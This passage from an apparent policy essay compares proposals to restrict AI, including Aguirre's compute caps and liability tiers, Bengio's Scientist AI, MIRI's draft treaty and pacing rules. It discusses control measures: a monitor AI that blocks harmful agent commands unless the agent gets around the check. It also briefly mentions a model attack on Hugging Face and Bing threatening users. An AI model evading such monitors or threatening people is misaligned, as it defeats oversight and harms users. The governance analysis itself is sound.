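Restarting reactor construction has been difficult, however. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion, partly because few workers had built one before. AI would also lose its experienced researchers during a long freeze, which might help the freeze last. But new researchers could learn from old papers and code much faster than construction workers can learn to build reactors.

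### Geoengineering and edited embryos

Other technologies show that people can turn down something valuable without a world government. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even small experiments. Studying it was also taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers rose more than 20-fold in two years.

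Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case of restraint, though AI Impacts has not investigated it. Restraint may not have required much sacrifice, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one.

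Neither technology had millions of paying customers when people turned against it. General-purpose AI does, which makes it more like alcohol, illegal drugs or pirated films. Readers of Heninger's essay raised these as cases where bans failed, because people can make or copy the product cheaply and in secret. Training a frontier model is still closer to building a reactor, but once a model is released with open weights, people can copy it as easily as a film. Governments therefore have a much better chance of stopping the next model than of withdrawing one that thousands of people have already downloaded. This is a practical reason to prefer a freeze to a strict narrow-only rule.

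## "Keep the Future Human": a plan for tools without AGI

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) sets out the most detailed version of the narrow-only rule. Hardly any of the systems he wanted to prevent existed then, so governments could have adopted his plan without taking much away from anyone, but it is less clear that they could do so now. The plan is milder than a ban on all general chatbots, because Aguirre would allow many general systems and restrict only a certain combination of abilities.

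### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines strong autonomy, strong generality and strong intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system has to do so across many tasks.

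A machine with all three could replace a worker completely, but a machine missing even one still needs a person. For example, AlphaFold needs a biologist to choose the protein, and a driverless car needs a passenger to choose the destination.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | strong | weak | arguably strong |
| AlphaFold | weak | weak | strong |
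| GPT-4, a chatbot from 2023 | weak | strong | weak |
| Coding agent from 2026 | strong | strong | probably strong |

Most of the first three rows follow Aguirre's examples. He doesn't rate the intelligence of driverless cars, but Waymo's safety record suggests that they match good human drivers. The coding agent is hard to classify because it works alone for hours, and the language model inside it can also discuss contracts or prove theorems. Its developer could still argue that it isn't an expert at enough different things, and cite the view of Genewein and colleagues that current models are not general enough to be AGI.

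Aguirre also counts a system as autonomous if people can "easily" make it so. Without this clause, a company could sell a passive model and leave its customers to add the simple loop that turns it into an agent. But under the clause, almost every capable chatbot of 2026 counts as autonomous, even if its owner only asks it questions. Aguirre hopes to keep systems that are general, intelligent and passive, but his definition may leave very few of them.

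### Caps on computation

The plan limits the computation used to train and run a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training could use at most 10²⁷ FLOP, and a running system at most 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or run at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above the cap, then negotiate the same limits with China and other countries.

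An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 of them running at full speed would reach the training cap in

10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about four months.

A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 32 years, so the cap affects only a few very rich companies.

The running cap is roughly what OpenAI's o3 model would have needed in early 2025 to solve puzzles at human speed. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each question of a difficult reasoning test, and a competent person needs 10 to 100 seconds for one, so matching that person's speed would take about 10²⁰ operations per second. A chatbot like GPT-4 needs only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ to produce text as fast as a person thinks, so the cap would allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies to work together.

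Governments would enforce the caps through the chips. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages, much as a modern phone does. An inspector's computer could check a chip's location by timing its replies. If a signed reply arrives within two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres. Chips could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Or they could require a licence that expires after a certain amount of computation, so authorities could shut down a model by not renewing the licence. Very few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so governments would need the cooperation of only a handful.

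### Liability for harm

Regulation is slow, and Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to come into force after it was proposed. He therefore wants to increase the legal liability of companies whose systems combine all three properties while regulators prepare the other rules.

Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's records. Under ordinary American law, the hospital usually has to show that somebody was careless, which is difficult if even the developer can't explain what the agent did. Under strict liability, the hospital only has to show that the agent caused the damage. Aguirre would make this liability "joint and several", so the hospital could claim the whole sum from any company that shares responsibility and leave the companies to divide the bill among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst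 cases, face criminal charges.

A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it uses at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow. These exemptions would make safer designs cheaper to sell, even before anyone has sued.

However, strict liability works best for harm that a company can pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sells an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $200 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion a year. If the agent earns $50 billion a year, the company will want to sell it.

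Politicians may also shield an industry they want to keep. In 1957 Congress limited what American nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, because insurers wouldn't cover a major one. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale disasters, and he would eventually rely on licences:

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
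| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

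A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that the chance of major harm is below a set level. Some narrow tools would need stricter treatment than the table suggests. For example, Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it only answered questions.

### Would today's models have to go?

In 2025 the training cap was higher than any existing model had reached, and it may still be. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these were among the most capable models in the world. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training.

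"Most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI training, supposes 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a bigger run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is the one that trained Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

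| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10²⁶ | below 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (supposition) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 30% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50% |
| Anthropic's run planned for 2027 (guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 150% |

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, associates leading models with a higher figure of roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, which would put them right at the cap. For Claude, Anthropic's statement is better evidence. Other labs usually keep their figures secret, so outsiders can't rule out that GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 is above the limit. The long-run trend doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI finds that the computation used for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run above the cap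 would follow one the size of Grok 4's within five months. But growth has been uneven, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

Aguirre's method of counting would raise some of these figures. If a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, Aguirre counts the computation for both. A small model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore exceed the cap if the larger model had taken 9.5 × 10²⁶. Read literally, his definition also includes the computation behind an AI system that wrote the training code, unless a person changed the code significantly. Since Claude now writes much of Anthropic's code, the total for each new Anthropic model would include part of the totals for earlier ones.

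The running cap wouldn't affect someone with a single coding agent, but it could affect the largest research projects. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. If each needed 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, together they used 10% to 100% of the cap. This estimate is rough because the figure for each agent is based on GPT-4, and the new agents probably worked faster than the speed of human thought.

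The licences are a bigger problem than the caps. If a 2026 coding agent is strong in all three properties, it belongs in tier 3, and its developer has to guarantee a limit on the risk. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of failure and a good reason to believe it, as engineers provide for aircraft. He also says that general AI systems are unpredictable in practice, so it is hard to see how any developer could provide that number now. Companies would have to withdraw their agents or make them much less autonomous. Governments could exempt agents already on sale and apply the rule only to new ones, but the plan would then be close to a freeze on such systems. Aguirre warns that a capability is "exceedingly difficult to roll back" once it has spread.

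The exemption for small models, by contrast, could be too broad. If regulators set it at 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest level Aguirre allows, most of the Claude models of 2026 could escape strict liability, even those that combine all three properties. They would still need a licence once licensing begins, but liability is supposed to protect the public until then.

McCandlish's disclosure is also the most damaging criticism of the caps, although it was not aimed at Aguirre. McCandlish says computation is a worse guide to the frontier than outsiders assume, because much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. McCandlish adds that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. If so, models that used less than a tenth of the computation Aguirre would permit have already attacked a real company.

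Aguirre anticipated part of this. He wrote that better algorithms might force governments to lower the caps. They might even make computation "largely irrelevant", and governments would then have to regulate capabilities directly. Anthropic now recommends that rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to 凤凰网 (ifeng.com). Sacks objects that such a low threshold would burden smaller companies and help the richest laboratories. This objection is weaker against Aguirre's plan, because at that level the plan only requires developers to register and report.

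Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed basing limits on pretraining loss instead of computation. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A laboratory would promise not to pass each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This would catch an efficient model that a cap on computation missed. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in autonomy, the property Aguirre most needs to measure.

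### Who would pay for tools?

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre predicts that tools would still be "an enormous industry". Companies that couldn't build ever larger models would spend their money making smaller ones better and more specialised. He is baffled that venture capitalists support AGI, since he expects the companies that build it to destroy the start-ups these investors fund.

Aguirre's own explanation of the race to AGI weakens this prediction. He argues that companies want AGI because employers will pay far more to replace a worker than to help one. Selling a $20-a-month tool to 500 million office workers would earn the industry $120 billion a year. Replacing 50 million workers and charging $30,000 a year for each would earn it $1.5 trillion.

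Aguirre is probably right that a large industry would survive. Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn about $120 billion a year, though some of that comes from agents his plan would restrict. But that is only about a sixth of the roughly $700 billion that technology companies were expected to spend on data centres in 2026. Investors are paying for much more than tools, and many would leave under his plan.

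Research on specialised tools doesn't need much money, as AlphaFold's small training run showed. Investors gave Isomorphic Labs $5 billion because a successful drug is very valuable even if nobody builds AGI. European governments pay for better weather forecasts because everybody uses them. But AlphaFold came from DeepMind, which wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Some of the best tools have been by-products of the search for AGI, and the plan would end the funding for that search.

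Tools that benefit society but have no obvious buyer would suffer most. Aguirre would like AI systems that help settle disputes, or that gather the views of a city's residents and answer questions about them, and he admits market incentives won't produce such tools. He proposes national research programmes, non-profit developers like Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and public funds that own shares in AI companies. These could work, but he says people urgently need real examples of AI development in the public interest.

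### What people would wait for

Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by giving up AGI. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" if developers could keep refining them. Aguirre's plan meets that condition better than a strict freeze does, because companies could keep improving tools that stay below the caps. In the growth model of Bloom and colleagues, only tools that keep getting better can sustain growth.

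The plan would also keep much of what scientists already use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using general language models, which help them review literature, write and program, almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. A strict narrow-only rule would ban those models, but Aguirre would allow general systems of roughly human ability.

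He also suggests mixing general and narrow AI. A developer could use half of its permitted computation for broad training and the other half for one field. The resulting model might be superhuman at mathematics but have only ordinary abilities elsewhere. This answers part of the case for generality well, because the model could still borrow ideas from other subjects. It wouldn't help the firm with the Portuguese shipping contracts, whose field is too small for anyone to devote so much computation to it, but that firm could keep an ordinary chatbot.

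Workers might do better with tools than with AGI. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages first rise with automation and then collapse. An accountant can serve twice as many clients if a machine does half of the work, but once the machine does all of it, nobody needs to pay the accountant more than the machine costs. In the model, stopping automation before wages collapse would preserve the higher wages. Aguirre still expects tools to displace many workers over several years, and he thinks governments will probably need to provide some form of basic income.

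The largest benefit Aguirre gives up is time. He accepts that cures will come later, but argues that if humanity waits until AGI is safe, "almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards. That is true if he counts future generations, but many people alive today would die before the cures arrive, as in Bostrom's argument against long delays.

He also doesn't promise that tools would be safe. They could still help someone make a chemical weapon, impersonate real people or keep users hooked on content that AI has tailored to them individually. He answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether society can manage all this.

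### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, questions whether a safe system has to be narrow. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that could answer questions on any subject, perhaps better than any human, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions.

The design has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available evidence and estimates how likely each is to be true. The other uses all of them to answer a question. Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver. If a theory with a probability of 70% implies a 10% risk, and a rival theory with a probability of 30% implies a 60% risk, the answer is

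0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%.

The system would treat what people write as evidence, not as truth. If a manufacturer says its drug is harmless, the system would have to explain why the manufacturer said so, and one possible reason is that the company wants to sell it. Bengio hopes this will make the system more honest than chatbots, which developers train partly to give answers that people like.

A Scientist AI could also supervise agents. Before an agent ran a command, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the command would cause serious harm, and other software would block it if the estimate was too high. People could then use agents without trusting them, but only if the estimates were good and the agent couldn't get around the check.

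A strict narrow-only rule would forbid this system because it is general. Aguirre's plan would put it in tier 2, since it is general and intelligent but not autonomous. But his caps on computation apply to passive systems too. Bengio and colleagues expect their design to become more accurate and safer with more computation. If they are right, the cap could eventually stop developers from making it safer.

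Money is another obstacle. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build the system, with about $30 million from donors. Anthropic spent more than 300 times as much on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026.

The main doubt is whether anyone can keep such a system passive. A programmer could ask it which command is most likely to complete a task, run that command, report the result and ask again. Nearly the same loop turned chatbots into coding agents. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be bad at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Both would make the system less useful, since a doctor who learns that a drug carries a 25% risk will usually want to know what to prescribe instead. A developer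 who wanted the system to answer such questions would have to control who used it and what software they connected to it, and could never publish its weights.

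## The draft treaty to halt AI research: could a freeze last?

Aguirre would let companies keep improving their AI up to a limit. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop most of that improvement too. In November 2025 they published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of 15 articles with a commentary on each. Because it is very detailed, it is a good test of whether a freeze could last.

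The United States and China would lead the treaty because they lead in AI. They would form an executive council in which each has a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections and update the rules. Other countries could join, and the drafters expect nearly all of them to.

### Limits on training

The rules depend on how much computation a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
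| Below 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Retraining an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The draft treaty's upper limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. The drafters set it low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and to leave a margin in case algorithms improved.

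Much useful AI would fit under these limits. AlphaFold 2 probably took less than 10²² FLOP to train, so its designers wouldn't have needed anyone's permission. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

### Finding and watching the chips

Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and put it in a registered data centre. Large data centres could stay in place under their present owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so it would be a poor way to train a forbidden model in secret.

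Inspectors would then check what the registered chips were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure the power each building draws, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between the chips, because chips exchange much more data during training than during inference. If the inspectors couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, its owner would have to switch off the chips.

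People could go on using existing models. Companies could also retrain them, for example to correct a fault, as long as the retraining used less than 10²³ FLOP.

### The ban on research

The treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

1. Better methods for training general-purpose AI.
2. Methods for training a model on chips scattered across many small sites.
3. Better ways to manufacture AI chips.
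4. Better designs for AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general AI.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons why limits on chips wouldn't be enough. Algorithms improve steadily, so each year a developer needs less computation to reach the same ability. They also improve in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Finally, researchers might invent a completely different kind of AI that needs very few chips.

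American and Chinese officials would enforce the ban by interviewing AI researchers, keeping track of where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. As a precedent for helping researchers who lose their jobs, the drafters cite a centre founded in 1994 that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

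The ban on chip research could do more than the negligible damage outside AI that the drafters hope for. Factories use some of the same processes to make AI chips and smartphone chips, so a ban on better manufacturing would probably slow improvements to both. It would also reduce the benefits of a freeze, since better hardware would no longer make existing AI agents much cheaper to run each year.

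### States that refuse to join

Members would not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state outside the treaty. That state's citizens could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres. The drafters hope that most governments would rather accept inspections than do without chips of their own.

If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The treaty would forbid them to annex territory or overthrow the government, and they would have to announce what would make them stop. Members that cheated would face the same measures.

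A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. This clause is necessary but hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The threat of air strikes against a nuclear power such as Russia would not be very credible, and if the United States or China left, nobody could safely force it to give up its chips.

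### How better algorithms wear away a cap

The drafters assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After five years, a fixed cap would then permit a model that once took

3⁵ = 243 times as much computation.

The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and may be out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025, estimates 16- to 60-fold and predicts about 20-fold for the following year.

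*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review from Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. After five years at the tenfold rate, developers could stay under the treaty's cap and still build systems that would once have taken 100,000 times as much computation.

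The treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 100 times that amount (10²⁶ FLOP). The table shows how soon a legal run at the limit could produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column assumes that the research ban prevents 80% of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | A fixed cap after five years permits what once took | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, without a research ban | With a ban that prevents 80% of progress |
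|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32 times as much | 6.6 | 33 |
| 3-fold | 243 times as much | 4.2 | 21 |
| 10-fold | 100,000 times as much | 2.0 | 10 |
| 20-fold | 3.2 million times as much | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 50-fold | 313 million times as much | 1.2 | 5.9 |

At the tenfold rate, a cap without a research ban would gain about two years. That short delay is the strongest argument for restricting research, and it applies to Aguirre's caps too. However, a model as good as today's best is not necessarily dangerous, since the treaty lets people keep using today's models. If the danger begins only with models that would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train today, all the times in the last two columns double.

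The high rates are hard to believe over long periods. Epoch AI points out that almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a tenfold yearly rate would make the newer methods about a million times more efficient, although the two models' algorithms look fairly similar. Companies also use different algorithms at any given time, which makes it hard to measure a single rate for the whole field.

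### How much progress would a research ban prevent?

Nobody knows whether 80% is realistic, because no government has tried to stop this kind of research. The answer depends on where the improvements come from.

If algorithmic improvements depend on bigger training runs, a cap on the size of those runs would prevent many of them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the older design it replaced. In small experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data could together explain most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. Companies kept gaining more from these two changes because they kept building bigger models. A cap would stop them from doing that,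 and might end much of the algorithmic progress as a result.

Researchers also need computation to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and test. A researcher with 16 chips might therefore have a brilliant idea and be unable to tell that it is one. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments with the transformer used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions about real models rest on extending the trend to runs 100,000 times larger.

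Improvements in training data would be harder to stop. Developers now filter their data carefully and have strong models write some of it. In one early case of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, a small language model kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the computation. The treaty would leave in use thousands of excellent models that could serve as teachers. Inspectors could keep distillation off the approved list for medium-sized training runs, but nobody would check runs below 10²² FLOP.

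The most recent evidence suggests that the ban would have to stop rapid progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined figures that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. Bigger training runs could explain part of this, but a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks more efficient use of computation is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

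If progress continued despite the ban, the technical body could lower the limits. It would learn about new methods by testing the medium-sized models that inspectors had approved. But each reduction would bring smaller clusters under surveillance. The drafters have considered a limit of eight chips instead of 16. If a gaming computer could eventually train a dangerous model, governments would have to inspect people's homes or give up enforcing the ban.

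### "The Closing Window"

*The Closing Window* (August 2026), by Barnett, one of the treaty's drafters, examines how governments could lose the ability to impose such a freeze. Smugglers could spread chips to places where inspectors can't find them. Developers could learn to train large models on many small clusters connected by the internet. The public could come to depend on AI, and AI companies could become rich enough to defeat any law they disliked. A war between the United States and China would make an agreement almost impossible.

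A government can reverse some of these changes, for example by breaking a company's political influence or resuming talks with a rival. Barnett considers advances in algorithms almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget them.

A dangerous model would also be almost impossible to take back. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so each fits on a portable hard drive. Companies store many copies during training. A government that deleted all of its copies might be unable to prove it, and its rivals would have good reason to suspect that it had kept one.

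Barnett wants people to keep using existing models because this makes a freeze cheaper and easier to accept. Taking away chatbots would anger their users at once, whereas stopping the next version would mostly disappoint investors. He is probably right, but as he also recognises, the more people rely on AI, the harder it becomes for a government to restrict it further if it turns out to be dangerous.

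This may already be a problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were too weak to help much in creating superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to distinguish training from inference. Anthropic's models now do more and more of its research, so a treaty that started in 2027 would probably also have to monitor how people use existing models.

One way to do this is to look for forbidden work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons. Another is to let chips run only approved models, which would mean withdrawing the most capable ones. As a last resort, Barnett would have states switch off their AI chips. That would give up the benefits of present AI, which the freeze was supposed to keep.

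Barnett knows of no reliable sign that would warn governments in time, so he recommends cheap steps now, such as locating existing chips, requiring new ones to report their location, and encouraging small companies to rent computing power instead of buying it. None of these would stop AI research, but a government that wanted to stop it later would need them.

### Rival states and secret projects

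A common objection is that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. The drafters agree that this would happen to a country that stopped alone. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China did. They conclude that a halt has to cover the whole world.

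China would have a reason to join, because the treaty would end America's lead. The drafters list this as a drawback for the United States. To sign, American leaders would have to believe that superintelligence was more dangerous than a China that had caught up. The drafters say neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

Mutual distrust doesn't rule out an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties, which reduced their long-range weapons. But such agreements don't always last. The INF Treaty on medium-range missiles had no end date, yet the United States withdrew after 32 years, accusing Russia of cheating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, though four countries outside it now have nuclear weapons. That is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, but a single failure of an AI freeze would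 be fatal if the drafters are right about superintelligence.

The drafters estimate that a secret project with 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and a little over three years to reach 10²⁶. With 10,000, it would reach 10²⁶ in about four months. Intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips from its power use and purchase records. The drafters are unsure whether the services could find 1,000, and think fewer than 100 might be quite hard to find. A secret project would also need skilled researchers. Their disappearance from public work might attract attention, and any of them could report the project in return for asylum abroad.

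The treaty has a weakness that its drafters don't discuss. Inspectors could visit a suspected secret site at short notice only if every member of the executive council agreed. At first, the council would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Refusing would look very suspicious, and both countries would still be spying on each other. But that suspicion might make the other side leave the treaty and start racing. The council should not let a member vote on an inspection of itself.

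### Surveillance and lost research

Many people would object to officials questioning scientists about their work. The drafters reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some research secret, and that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This reply is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but people who don't expect it will see the treaty only as surveillance.

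A ban on publishing better training methods could also face a free speech challenge in the United States. American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether that rule violated freedom of speech. A ban on publishing training methods would raise the same question about a subject millions of people have studied.

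The treaty would harm medicine less than a ban on all AI research, because researchers could still build narrow systems for science. But specialists borrow ideas from general research, as AlphaFold's designers did, and the treaty would cut off many of those ideas. American and Chinese inspectors would also both have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP, so either country could block a cancer model from a company in the other. The draft allows for general exemptions, but both governments would have to accept those too.

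### A freeze needs an exit

The drafters intend the treaty to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Before the treaty is lifted, they would want a field of safety research with years of proven success, broad agreement that its methods work, and a single, internationally monitored project to build the first systems. Governments might add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

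Yudkowsky and Soares want a similar ban, but they answer "No" to the title question of *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page that accompanies their book. They expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods, or that someone would get around the ban. They also don't want the ban to be permanent, because they hope humanity's descendants will one day explore the stars.

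Their preferred exit is to use biotechnology to make people much more intelligent. These people would then work out how to build superintelligence safely, ideally without needing to learn from failed attempts. Since they would probably not lead laboratories before the 2050s, the freeze would have to last at least 25 years. If the treaty's limit has a margin of 100, it lasts for

2 ÷ (*g* × (1 − *s*)) years,

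where *g* is the number of factors of ten by which the computation needed would normally fall each year, and *s* is the share of that progress the ban prevents. With a tenfold yearly fall, *g* is 1, and the ban would have to prevent 92% of progress to last 25 years. With a threefold fall, *g* is about 0.48, and 83% would be enough. If governments lowered the limit to 10²² FLOP, the margin would grow to 10,000 and the requirements would drop to 84% and 66%. These are ambitious targets, though perhaps not impossible ones if the countries that matter really want to meet them.

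Safety research might offer a faster way out of the freeze. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers could spend decades studying existing models. For example, nobody fully understands why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023. Researchers could study this behaviour without building anything more powerful.

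The same research could weaken the freeze. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people who study today's models would learn how to build more efficient ones long before they learned how to make them safe. The treaty's officials would have to decide which experiments to allow and which results to keep secret. Being too strict would stall safety research, while being too lenient would weaken the cap faster.

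A freeze that also banned safety research would have no way out unless smarter people or some other development offered one. It would keep AI out of dangerous hands only until someone cheated or a legal training run became powerful enough to be dangerous, and by then nobody would know any more about controlling a superintelligence than they do now. Stopping all AI research is therefore a worse policy than it sounds, even for someone who believes everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about the danger.

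### Slowing down without stopping

In 2026 people inside the AI companies proposed going slower instead. In an open letter in July, more than 1,100 employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. In September, Amodei (2026) joined them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that safety work needs time to catch up. Two months later, he set out principles for a law.

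The main idea is a waiting period before a company may use a powerful new model to help build the next one. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already adopted a voluntary 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

A wait of 90 days would not slow progress much. If a company that produces a new model every four months did no research while it waited, each model would take seven months. In practice its staff would keep working with the previous model, so the delay would be shorter. If algorithms continued to improve tenfold a year, they would become about 1.8 times more efficient in that time. The wait would still give safety researchers a chance to examine a model before it shaped its successor.

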